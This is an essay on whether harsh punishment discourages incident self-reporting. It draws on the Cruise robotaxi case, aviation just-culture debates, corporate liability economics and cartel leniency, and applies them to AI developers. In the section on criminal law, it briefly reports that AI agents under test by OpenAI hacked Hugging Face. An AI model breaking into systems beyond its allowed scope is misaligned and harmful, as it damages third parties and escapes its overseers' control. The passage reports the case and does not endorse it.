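# Does Harsh Punishment Reduce Incident Self-Reporting? Evidence from Regulated Industries and What It Means for AI Companies

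## What incident self-reporting is and how punishment can affect it

Incident self-reporting is when people or companies tell an employer or regulator about a safety incident they were involved in. Pilots, nurses, chemical plants and car companies do this, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the law requires it. The incidents they report can lead to fines, prosecution or the loss of a licence. Lawmakers who raise these penalties hope to make work safer, but heavier penalties may also discourage reporting. This tradeoff now matters for frontier developers, which recent US state laws define as the companies that train the most capable AI models, because those laws require them to report certain incidents.

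On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to the company Cruise. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff spent the night telling reporters about the human driver. At 3:45 in the morning, Cruise's director of systems integrity, an engineer, studied data that the car had sent to a support centre and worked out that it had moved again with the woman beneath it. He posted this in a company chat channel with 77 employees, at a time when Cruise had not yet told any regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise (2024) released, identified nobody else in the company who had opened that data before him.

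Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and a false report could lead to a criminal charge. In some countries and industries, the people responsible for a dangerous failure can go to prison for it. An engineer who knows of such a failure has to choose whether to report it, and a few hours later the company faces the same choice.

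### The path of a report

Several people handle an incident report before it reaches the regulator. Someone has to notice the incident, recognize that it matters, and tell a manager. Lawyers and public-relations staff then review what the company will disclose, and the company tells the regulator.

News of the dragging spread quickly inside Cruise, but the company was slow to report it to regulators. More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting at 6 a.m., an engineer checked during the call that somebody would bring up the car's movement, and the chief operating officer wrote to six other senior leaders about it at 6:25. While preparing for a video call with NHTSA that morning, the deputy general counsel called the movement the "biggest issue candidly", but the team planned to play the full video and wait for questions. The connection failed, the regulators did not see the dragging, and nobody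 mentioned it. A paralegal who had not heard about the dragging drafted the written one-day report, and the in-house lawyers who reviewed the draft did not add it. The ten-day report also left it out. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that first afternoon, but it did not describe the dragging in a report until November 3, after its parent company, General Motors, pressed for it. By then California's motor vehicle department had suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

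Quinn Emanuel's lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that anyone set out to deceive. Prosecutors, however, charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, and Cruise admitted the charge.

The threat of punishing individuals mainly affects whoever saw the incident and must decide whether to tell a manager, while the threat of punishing the company affects the lawyers and executives who decide what to disclose outside it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems, describes how companies that want to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The two threats can overlap. A law that makes directors personally liable gives them reason to fear for themselves, and a company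 can pass its own punishment down to employees. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for ensuring that the employees it held responsible no longer worked there, which engineers at other companies may remember when deciding whether to report an incident.

Etienne (2010), in *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, studied a French chemical plant where the device that stirred a reaction vessel failed twice, once in a power cut and once through a software fault. Each time the reaction ran out of control, but a catch tank and a gas scrubber contained nearly all of the release and nobody outside noticed. The managers recorded both events, told the American parent company and asked outside researchers for a technical fix. They did not tell the inspectorate, although failure to report is a crime in France with a minimum fine of €1,500. The safety manager pointed to a sister plant where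 the inspector had halted production after managers reported an event. That halt cannot have been the original reason, because it happened after the managers had failed to report. Etienne concluded that fear of the penalty for not reporting mattered very little compared with production targets, reputation and the parent company's rules, which required only internal reports.

He also asked safety representatives at the 240 French chemical plants in the highest hazard class what they would do after an incident, and about a third replied. Of those, 7.9 percent said they would report it at once, 86.8 percent said they would first assess it internally and then decide whether to report it, and 5.3 percent said they would not report it.

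People also stay silent for reasons other than punishment. The National Academies published an account of a chemical plant whose near-miss reporting system guaranteed that staff would not be punished. After about seven years of operation, the reports that researchers analysed included no mistakes that operators had made and then corrected on their own.

### Incidents, near misses and the duty to report

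An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a safety rule or control. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, like the two runaway reactions in France. Most incidents are near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

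Reporting is mandatory when a regulation requires an organisation to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency, and voluntary when an agency or professional body only invites reports. Mandatory schemes mostly cover deaths, serious injuries and other severe events, while near misses usually fall under voluntary ones. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) adds citizen reporting, which is not self-reporting because journalists, watchdogs and members of the public report other people's incidents.

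*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a legal duty to report into an addressee (who must receive the report), a trigger (which event starts the duty), a timeframe and a consequence for not reporting. The European data-protection law has all of these, with a named authority, a 72-hour deadline and fines. Most of the AI provisions in the survey name a body to report to but leave the trigger or the deadline undefined, which gives a company's lawyers a lot of room to argue about whether or when it had to report.

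### The kinds of punishment

Cruise faced several kinds of punishment within about a year. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil fine, a money penalty without a criminal charge, over incomplete crash reports. Cruise also faced a criminal charge but avoided a conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, which the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under the agreement, the company paid $500,000, and prosecutors could revive the charge for three years if it broke the terms. Losing its permit stopped Cruise's driverless service in California, and bad publicity had worried its executives before any regulator acted.

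That settlement did not include two other kinds of punishment. Prosecutors can charge individuals, who may then face a fine or prison. *Individual Liability and the Development of Defensive Engineering* (2020) notes that sanctions on individual engineers have increased after major failures such as the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Injured people can also sue. A European Union directive makes it easier from December 2026 to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, Axios reported in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

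The certainty of a punishment is how likely it is, and its severity is how heavy it is. A punishment can be severe but unlikely. In 2007 France had about 51,000 industrial sites under its stricter licensing regime. According to Etienne, inspectors issued 3,490 formal notices that year and sent 1,557 cases to prosecutors, while prefects, the senior state officials in each region, suspended production 96 times and closed 41 sites. Most of these actions concerned sites under the stricter regime. Production halts were rare and very expensive, and they were the penalty that plant managers talked about. Certainty also depends on the detection probability, the chance that somebody discovers a hidden incident. That chance is small for a runaway reaction inside a sealed vessel.

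### How many incidents become reports

The true count is the number of incidents that happened, and the reported count is the number that were recorded. The reported count equals the true count multiplied by the share of incidents that somebody inside the organization noticed and by the disclosure rate, which is the share of noticed incidents that the person or company reported.

reported count = true count × share noticed × disclosure rate

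Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year, staff notice 80 percent of them, and the company reports half of what staff notice. The regulator receives 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 reports. Then a harsh law takes effect. People work more carefully, so incidents fall to 80. Staff still notice 80 percent of them, but the company now reports only a quarter of what they notice. The regulator receives 80 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 16 reports. Reports have fallen by 60 percent, while incidents have fallen by 20 percent.

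A minister could present the fall from 40 to 16 as a triumph. The same 16 reports would also arrive if the law had made work much safer, or no safer at all:

| Situation | True count | Share noticed | Disclosure rate | Reports | Incidents the regulator never hears of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| Some deterrence, more hiding | 80 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 16 | 64 |
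| Deterrence only | 40 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 16 | 24 |
| Hiding only | 100 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 84 |
| Staff stop looking | 100 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 16 | 84 |

In the mixed case, incidents fell, but the number unknown to the regulator rose from 60 to 64. The last row matters because a company can protect itself by monitoring less, without hiding anything it knows. Telling these situations apart requires evidence from outside the reporting system.

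The fractions are hard to measure because someone independent has to count the incidents first, but such a count exists for US hospitals. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed the care of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 harm events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Hospitals had failed to capture about half of such events, HHS OIG reported in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm and explained them as known complications or side effects.

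Hospitals disclosed even fewer harm events to outside bodies. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, from HHS OIG, covers a sample of 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these externally, and they reported 5 (one in three). They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 (about one in eleven). Overall, they disclosed 12 of the 94. Since hospitals captured only half of harm events, this suggests that roughly 6 in every 100 were reported to anyone outside, though the sample is small.

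An earlier HHS OIG study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that these systems captured only 14 percent of harm events. The later figure does not prove an improvement, because it also counts events that hospitals caught through other surveillance systems. In the earlier study, staff had not perceived 61 percent of all harm events as reportable. A penalty for concealment cannot make staff report an event that nobody at the hospital considers an incident, although it may push hospitals to train staff and widen their definitions.

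AI developers have the same kind of gap. *Deviant Machines* (2026) calls it the dark figure, the criminologists' term for crimes that never reach the statistics. The AI company Anthropic missed one of four incidents when it first scanned for them.

### Why reports matter

Near misses let people learn without anyone being injured. Reports also give early warning. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, eight similar incidents had occurred on the site; staff had left three unreported and investigated only two. Regulators of a new technology may not know what to look for, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes adverse-event reports as valuable because they reveal harms and sources of risk that nobody anticipated.

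Reports also serve accountability, since a regulator cannot penalise or correct what it does not know about. This can undercut the other uses of reports. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a person who expects a fine will not volunteer information that others could learn from.

How much a lost report matters depends on what people would have done with it. In the worked example, the harsh law prevents 20 incidents but leaves the regulator with 24 fewer reports. If all incidents are equally harmful, the law does more harm than good when each lost report would have prevented more than 20/24, or about 0.83, later incidents on average. A report that leads to the grounding of a faulty aircraft type could prevent many times that number. Most hospital reports would probably prevent fewer, since hospitals investigated few of the events they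 captured and made improvements after even fewer.

People who disagree about harsh penalties largely disagree about whether they raise or lower the disclosure rate. Many people in aviation believe punishment leads people to hide incidents because, as the trade publication AIN (2025) argued, fear of prosecution discourages them from sharing what they know. They favour a just culture, a rule that spares honest mistakes but not intentional violations or gross negligence, which is carelessness so extreme that legal protections for people who report usually don't cover it.

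Others hold that companies disclose bad news only when staying silent could hurt them more. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues for mandatory reporting partly on the grounds that companies are likely to be reluctant to disclose serious events.

The remaining position is that lawmakers can set penalties and mandated controls so that hiding an incident brings no advantage. They can offer a reporting discount, which reduces or waives the penalty for those who report promptly and correct the problem. They can also add a concealment penalty for hiding an incident, on top of the penalty for the incident itself. British aviation comes close to this. According to AIN's *Voluntary versus Mandatory Safety Reporting Systems*, the authorities punish a pilot for failing to report but not for the reported event, except in cases of gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

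## The case that harsh punishment drives incidents out of sight

In 1996 mechanics at the maintenance firm SabreTech loaded oxygen generators without safety caps into the hold of a ValuJet airliner. The aircraft caught fire and all 110 people on board died. Prosecutors charged the firm and some of its employees. David North, editor of the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, supported the prosecution and wrote that there had to be "some fear that not doing one's job correctly could lead to prosecution".

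The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008) quoted North in *Just culture* and disagreed, arguing that threats of prosecution deter people from reporting errors but not from making them. Nobody chooses to make a slip, so threats do little to prevent slips, but they can easily change whether people choose to tell anyone afterwards.

Dekker describes an anaesthetist whose drawer held a paralysing drug beside the drug that reverses it, both in vials with yellow labels and yellow caps. At the end of an operation, he injected the paralysing drug again instead of the reversal drug. The patient was not harmed. When he mentioned the mistake to his colleagues, he learned that they had made it too, but none had spoken out. Punishing him would not have changed how the drugs were stored. Dekker suggests that the others may have kept quiet because they felt unable to change their working conditions, and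 does not claim that fear of prosecution was the reason.

Patrick Hudson, writing as a psychologist at Leiden University, reached a similar view in *Drawing the Line*, a paper on how the Netherlands should apply European reporting rules. He accepts that deterrence might work on behaviour that people can recognise as wrong while they are doing it, such as drinking before a shift. For everything else, he sees no evidence that the threat of prosecution makes aviation professionals more careful. He thinks it may make them less safe, because they focus on whatever might get them into trouble. A lack of evidence is weak support for such a strong claim, and the stronger part of the case concerns reporting.

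EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic management, warned that unwarranted prosecution produces a "don't get caught" culture with few reports and little improvement, Moxon reported in *Flight International*. It cited the Netherlands, where controllers filed fewer reports after prosecutors took three controllers to court.

### How fear changes what people report

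An incident report can incriminate the person who files it. Dekker lists several ways a report can reach a prosecutor: freedom-of-information laws open internal files, a judge can read a published accident report, and an inspector's list of "violations" can become a list of charges. After a pipeline explosion killed three people near Bellingham, Washington, in 1999, federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation while the National Transportation Safety Board was still working out the cause. Several pipeline employees invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves and refused to answer questions from the safety investigators as well as the police.

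Fear can also spread to people who have done nothing wrong. After a 1995 airliner crash in New Zealand killed four people, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording for a possible manslaughter case against the pilots. Other pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their own flights. If one of those flights had crashed, investigators would have had no cockpit recording, whether or not anyone had committed a crime.

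People who still report become selective. EUROCONTROL's *ATM Incident Reporting Culture* (2005), on air traffic management, found that where national law did not protect reporters, controllers reported little, and usually only events they could not get away with hiding. In Dekker's book chapter *Is Criminalization Bad For Safety?*, many controllers admit that they file a report only when someone else, such as the pilot, might disclose the incident anyway. The disclosure rate then depends on how likely detection is, and the regulator mostly learns of incidents it would have heard about from someone else.

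Reports can also drift towards harmless events and other people's mistakes. The task force noted that controllers often filed reports "against" the pilots involved. In EUROCONTROL's voluntary scheme, most reports came from pilots, and FlightGlobal reported concern that fear of employers or the law was keeping controllers from reporting. Reports may also be skewed for reasons other than fear. Hudson cites a study of a petrochemical company in which near-miss reports focused on hardware and design, while accidents had more to do with organisation and conflicting goals. The suggested explanation was that staff reported what they thought somebody might fix.

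Filing a report does not guarantee cooperation afterwards. A EUROCONTROL task force found that aviation staff were not cooperating fully with investigators, mainly because courts, civil litigants, the media or their employers might use what they said. Some air traffic services suspended controllers during the investigation of every reported incident, which cut their pay. This penalty is mild but almost certain, and it falls only on people whose incidents come to light. However, the task force identified a poor safety culture, including fear of blame and a lack of feedback and follow-up, as the most important obstacle to reporting. Better legal protection alone might therefore not bring in many more reports.

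Organisations also restrict access to safety information to protect themselves legally. Dekker's later review, *The criminalization of human error in aviation and healthcare* (2011), describes Canadian airlines that asked their regulator to sign a non-disclosure agreement before safety inspections. Elsewhere, organisations have kept a safety investigation open until the time limit for prosecution expired, or destroyed safety data before outsiders could obtain it. These responses keep information from prosecutors and from people who could use it to prevent the next accident.

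### Why a company may choose not to look

An American company also cannot withhold records on the ground that they incriminate it, so its simplest protection is not to create them. The "staff stop looking" row in the earlier worked example covers this case.

The law professor Jennifer Arlen (1994) set out this idea in economic terms in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. She considered strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' offences whatever it did to prevent them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, restated the argument using the example of a securities firm deciding whether to record its brokers' phone calls. Recording deters some fraud, which lowers the firm's expected fines, but it also makes the government more likely to catch the remaining fraud, which raises them. The government used one trading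 firm's own taped calls as evidence against it.

Their example has five brokers committing offences when the firm does not monitor, each with a one-in-five chance of leading to a fine. Monitoring cuts the offences to three but raises the chance to one in two. The expected fines are:

expected fines = number of offences × chance that each leads to a fine × size of the fine

The last row of the table uses a variant Arlen and Kraakman also give, in which monitoring deters more and detects less. The dollar amounts are illustrative.

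| Firm's choice | Offences | Chance of a fine | Expected fines at $1 million each | Expected fines at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 5 | 1/5 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Monitoring that mostly detects | 3 | 1/2 | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| Monitoring that mostly deters | 2 | 1/3 | $0.67 million | $6.7 million |

In the second row, monitoring prevents two offences but still leaves the firm worse off, even before it pays for the recording equipment. The loss grows with the fine. Monitoring adds $500,000 to the firm's expected fines at $1 million per offence and $5 million at $10 million per offence, so no fine, however large, would make monitoring worthwhile for this firm.

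In the third row, the larger fine encourages monitoring instead. Suppose monitoring costs $1 million. With the smaller fine, it saves the firm only $330,000, so the firm does not monitor. With the larger fine, it saves $3.3 million, so the firm does. Heavier punishment therefore discourages monitoring only when monitoring raises the number of offences the firm can expect to be fined for. That number rises from 1 to 1.5 in the second row and falls from 1 to about 0.67 in the third. Anyone who uses Arlen's argument against a particular law has to show that monitoring is likely to raise that number.

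The argument is strongest for incidents that outsiders are unlikely to notice, which include most near misses. Monitoring adds no liability when the authorities would learn of the event and blame the company anyway, as they would after a large explosion. Strict liability also rewards measures that prevent offences without making them easier to detect, such as locks on a pharmaceutical warehouse or tighter control of cash. A company facing heavy fines might therefore spend more on barriers and less on finding out whether they work.

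Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate misconduct, though they thought the basic structure also applied to accidental harm under strict liability. A chemical plant probably learns more about prevention from recording a near miss than a bank does from recording a fraud. If so, safety monitoring will more often resemble the third row than the second.

### What the position accepts

Few people who hold this view want to abolish punishment. In *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the Global Aviation Information Network (GAIN), a joint industry and government group, rejected a "no-blame" culture as neither feasible nor desirable. EUROCONTROL's definition of a just culture, quoted in FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol bemoans reluctance of staff to report lapses*, protects front-line staff only for conduct "commensurate with their experience or training". James Reason, the psychologist who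 wrote the foreword to GAIN's guide, estimated that only around 10 percent of the actions that contribute to bad events are culpable.

Arlen is even further from opposing punishment. She proposes reducing a company's liability when it monitors and reports properly, and she still argues that corporate criminal prosecution is needed, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*.

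Dekker goes furthest, calling for organisations to abolish financial and professional penalties, including suspension, after an incident. But his 2011 review covers only aviation and healthcare. He left out workplace safety, where many people believe that managers who exploit workers should face criminal charges, and road traffic, where the public broadly supports punishing recklessness. He also wrote that the harm to reporting seemed better established in aviation and healthcare than in workplace safety or road traffic. Anyone applying his argument to a company's executives has to explain why they are more like pilots than like the managers of a dangerous building site.

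### Who draws the line, and when

Most people who hold this view accept some punishment, so it matters how employees can tell in advance whether a report will lead to it. GAIN's guide reproduces a decision tree by Reason. The first steps are to check whether the person intended the act and its consequences, had taken drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke a workable rule. The next is a substitution test, which checks whether another competent and similarly qualified person would have made the same error in the same circumstances.

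Hudson gives an example of what the test can reveal. When a Singapore Airlines crew took off from the wrong runway at Taipei, it looked like a single terrible blunder until it emerged that the same error had occurred the evening before, and more often before that. The airline did not know about these cases because nobody had reported them to the airport.

Dekker thinks such tests don't settle the argument, because someone still has to decide what a competent person would have done, or how far below the normal standard is too far. His example is a British surgeon in New Zealand who faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. The same deaths could be evidence that the hospital lacked quality controls, since the surgeon testified that he had no regular junior staff and operated with medical students. In Dekker's view, a court that finds a crime has chosen one description among several,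 so the more important question is who has the power to choose.

European law illustrates his point. A 2003 directive barred governments from prosecuting unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that they learned of only through mandatory incident reports, except in cases of gross negligence. But the directive left national criminal law in force, and national courts decide what counts as gross negligence, so a controller could not be sure of protection. In Sweden, a court convicted a nurse for a type of medication error that others had reported to the regulator more than 300 times that year.

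Dekker considers several alternatives, each with problems. A judge could screen a prosecutor's case before it proceeds. A prosecutor with aviation experience could work inside the regulator, but the regulator may have contributed to the accident and prefer to blame a pilot. Professional boards could decide, but they might sacrifice a member to protect the profession's reputation.

Hudson is more concerned with timing. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias), and prosecutors always know how it ended. He therefore proposes that the industry and prosecutors jointly write and publish a list of unacceptable behaviour before anything happens, and never apply changes retrospectively. The list would include sabotage, working drunk, horseplay, and using the wrong tools when the right ones are at hand. People would have to report everything else,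 and in return would receive immunity for it.

This would remove much of the uncertainty, but not all. Hudson's list also includes "reckless behaviours", which someone would have to identify after the event, and actions that the rules explicitly forbid. He argues in the same paper that people often break rules because the rules are impossible to follow or because they are trying to help their employer. Dekker's question about who decides would still apply in those cases.

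### The charge of special pleading

Critics reply that pilots and doctors are asking for a privilege that nobody else has. EUROCONTROL's task force found that legal protection for voluntary reports was very controversial in many countries, because other professions could demand the same protection and governments might have to overhaul their criminal codes.

Dekker answers that blaming people is different from holding them accountable. Someone who expects punishment gives a shorter account of what happened and does less to help put it right. He favors forward-looking accountability, which focuses on who must fix the problem. He also notes that some victims oppose prosecution. After a mid-air collision over Zagreb killed 176 people in 1976, the father of one victim campaigned to keep an air traffic controller out of jail, and later to free him. A handful of such cases cannot show what most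 bereaved families want.

Hudson's answer is stronger because it offers the public something in return. Professionals would gain immunity for honest errors but would have a legal duty to report them, a duty ordinary citizens do not have when they make mistakes. He concedes that some people who behaved badly might go free, but argues that the public may lose more when errors go unreported. He also thinks victims mostly sue when professionals deny a mistake and cover it up.

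Dekker acknowledges that the bargain has a drawback, because protecting reports can keep them from patients and families who have every right to know what happened. The bargain also fits individuals better than companies, since a company may have saved money by taking the risk that led to an incident, while a nurse gains nothing from a medication error.

### What the position predicts

If the position is right, several things should show up in records:

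- Voluntary reports should fall soon after a prominent prosecution and rise after a law protects reporters, while a count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report stays roughly level.
- The fall should be largest for incidents that only the person involved knows about. Reports of events that others witnessed should hold up better.
- Investigators of serious accidents should find more earlier near misses that nobody reported where punishment is harsher.
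- Companies that face heavier strict liability should cut back on audits and monitoring, especially where these would uncover incidents that outsiders could not see. Spending on physical safeguards should not fall in the same way.
- Protection with a short, published list of exceptions should bring in more reports than protection with a vague exception for gross negligence.

Dekker has called the drop in reporting under harsh punishment well documented in aviation, but in the same review he asked for more systematic and quantitative research. He and Hudson also claim that the threat of prosecution does not reduce errors, which needs separate evidence from accident rates. If accidents and reports both fell after a harsh law, the law could have reduced errors even though it also discouraged reporting.

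## The case that punishment is what makes companies report

Dekker argues that threats affect whether people report errors, not whether they make them. Supporters of punishment can draw the opposite lesson, that if threats work on deliberate choices, lawmakers should threaten companies that stay silent, because a company with nothing to fear has no reason to report.

### Why a confession needs a threat

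The economist Gary Becker set out the theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. He treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Governments can change that choice by raising the expected penalty. For a company that hides an incident:

expected penalty = detection probability × fine

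Suppose the fine for an incident is $10 million and the regulator has a 5 percent chance of discovering it. The expected penalty for hiding it is $500,000. If the regulator waives the fine for companies that confess, but confessing still costs $1 million in lawsuits, lost production and bad publicity, the company does better by staying silent. If the chance of discovery rises to 20 percent, the expected penalty becomes $2 million and confessing is cheaper. If either the fine or the chance of discovery is zero, hiding the incident costs nothing, and even a small cost of reporting is enough to deter the company.

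The French chemical plant in Etienne's study fits this account, because the fine for not reporting was small and outsiders were unlikely to notice the runaway reactions.

Price-fixing cartels, in which companies secretly agree not to compete, provide better evidence that fear produces confessions. Under the US leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess pays no criminal fine and its cooperating employees avoid prison, while prosecutors pursue the others. In the speech *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program*, Hammond (2004), then a senior antitrust prosecutor, said such a programme needs severe penalties, a real fear of detection and predictable treatment. He described cartels that operated in Europe and Asia but stayed out of the United States because their members did not want to risk prison there.

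A company may also confess because it fears that its own staff will do so first. In one of Hammond's examples, a secretary tells the company's chief lawyer that her boss has been fixing prices. Nobody on the board was involved, but the boss or the secretary could go to the government and claim leniency personally, leaving the company to face prosecution.

Only part of this carries over to safety incidents. In slides on the programme, the U.S. Department of Justice wrote that leniency would make no sense for most other offences. Cartels are hard to prove without an insider, and prosecutors can always pursue the remaining members after one confesses. A chemical plant that hides a runaway reaction has no rival that might confess first, but its engineers know what happened and, like the secretary, could report it if the law gave them a reason to.

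The programme's history also suggests that the threat of punishment is not enough to make companies report. The first version, from 1978, attracted about one application a year. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for companies that came forward before an investigation began, extended it to their cooperating staff, and opened a route for some companies already under investigation. Applications rose nearly twentyfold, although none of these changes increased penalties. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) analysed 20 years of US cartel cases and found results consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

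### Why certainty may matter more than severity

In Becker's model, doubling the fine deters offenders who are indifferent to risk as much as doubling the probability of punishment. Since police and trials cost money and larger fines cost the government very little, it would then be cheapest to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. Taken alone, his argument can easily support severe punishment. People with experience of the courts commonly believe that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its size, and Becker quoted a British peer's view that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment". In his model, this holds only if offenders like taking risks.

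Certainty is also preferable for a simpler reason when the aim is to get incidents reported. The table assumes that a company pays the full fine whether it reports the incident or the regulator discovers it.

| Detection probability | Fine | Expected cost of hiding | Cost of reporting | Saved by hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million | $10 million | $9.5 million |
| 5% | $40 million | $2 million | $40 million | $38 million |
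| 20% | $10 million | $2 million | $10 million | $8 million |

Quadrupling the fine and quadrupling the detection probability both raise the expected cost of hiding to $2 million. A risk-neutral company that plans to hide any incident therefore has the same incentive to prevent one under either change. But the larger fine makes hiding far more attractive than reporting, while better detection makes hiding slightly less attractive than reporting.

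Where outsiders rarely discover incidents, heavier fines can discourage reporting, as Dekker and Hudson expect. In all three rows, the company also does better by hiding the incident, so even the case for punishment depends on either near-certain detection or more lenient treatment of companies that confess.

Severe penalties still matter when detection is poor. Arlen and Kraakman argue that a company's liability should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an offence does $50 million of harm and the government detects one in a hundred, the fine should be $5 billion. Many companies could not pay that. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, make a similar point about compensation claims, which cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid harms that would cost more than it is worth. Once a penalty reaches the most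 a company can pay, only better detection can raise the expected penalty.

The evidence on how much severity matters is mixed. In 2004 Congress raised the maximum prison term for cartel offences from three years to ten and the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million. It also reduced the damages that leniency applicants had to pay to victims. *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (GAO, 2011), a report by the US government's audit office, found that companies and individuals made 78 leniency applications in the six years before the law and 81 in the six years after. But successful applications from companies that were not already under investigation, about cartels unknown to prosecutors, rose from 17 to 33.

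The law changed both penalties and damages, while other countries were introducing leniency programmes of their own, so GAO could not isolate its effect. The total could also have stayed steady despite a higher disclosure rate if the law had reduced the number of cartels. Defence lawyers for 18 successful applicants all said that the threat of prison, corporate fines or both had mattered most, but 14 of those applications came before the increase, so the old penalties were evidently enough to prompt confessions.

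In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2014) found that making punishment more certain reduced pollution more than making it more severe where environmental enforcement was strong, but that doing either could backfire where enforcement was weak.

### What criminal law adds

Arlen told Corporate Crime Reporter that most economists would see little difference between a civil and a criminal fine, on the view that only the expected penalty matters. Darryl Slabe, an AI liability researcher and former policy adviser in Australia, disagrees. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), he argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns what the company did. A court can also restrain the company, for example by ordering it to withdraw an AI model, or put it on probation and make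 it build a compliance programme under supervision.

Regulators can do some of this without a prosecution, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permit. Many can also order a company to change its procedures, but public condemnation by a court is harder to replace.

Civil claims also depend on a victim who is willing to sue. Slabe gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe thinks this was a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry, but it left nobody to test in public whether OpenAI had been careful enough.

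### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe argues that no existing crime squarely fits such a case. US law holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, while English law requires the crime to be committed by a senior manager acting within their authority. Both require a human with a guilty mind. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat the AI system as if it were an employee. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on its safeguards, and that a court would have to infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct that could be difficult to prove.

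He proposes a new offence with two elements:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. Prosecutors would not have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it internally counts as deployment, so a company could be liable for a system it never released.

The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe describes this as a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed. The company has to prove its case because it holds the evidence, and the court examines its safeguards in public.

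His template is section 199 of the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. A large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it or its clients, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Its managers need not have known of the fraud. The organisation must prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, according to the Home Office's guidance on the Act (2024). The offence took effect in September 2025. Britain has similar offences for bribery and tax evasion.

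Slabe's version is harsher than this template in one respect. British prosecutors must prove that a person committed fraud before a court considers the company's procedures, whereas an AI system may cause harm without any human wrongdoing. In that case, only the precautions defence would separate a careless company from an unlucky one, and courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable in a field with few settled standards.

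He finds American precedents in *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for their employees' acts. The officers need not have taken part in the violation or known about it, but they could escape conviction by showing that they had been powerless to prevent it. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully neglect its anti-money-laundering programme, and TD Bank pleaded guilty over such failures in 2024. Slabe takes from Australia the idea that a company can be at fault because of its culture. He also led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences there, which carry fines in the tens of millions and up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a death.

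Slabe rejects strict criminal liability for the main offence he proposes because it would convict careful companies alongside careless ones and weaken the condemnation a conviction carries. He would accept it for narrower failures, such as missing a reporting deadline. These narrower offences could matter more for disclosure than the main one, since they directly penalise failing to report.

He also concedes that offences like these rarely produce convictions, and says their purpose is to change industry practice. This is in some tension with the case for certainty. Companies may improve their safeguards because a trial would be so damaging, but if prosecutions are very rare, they may reasonably conclude that the risk is small.

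### Accountability and the free pass

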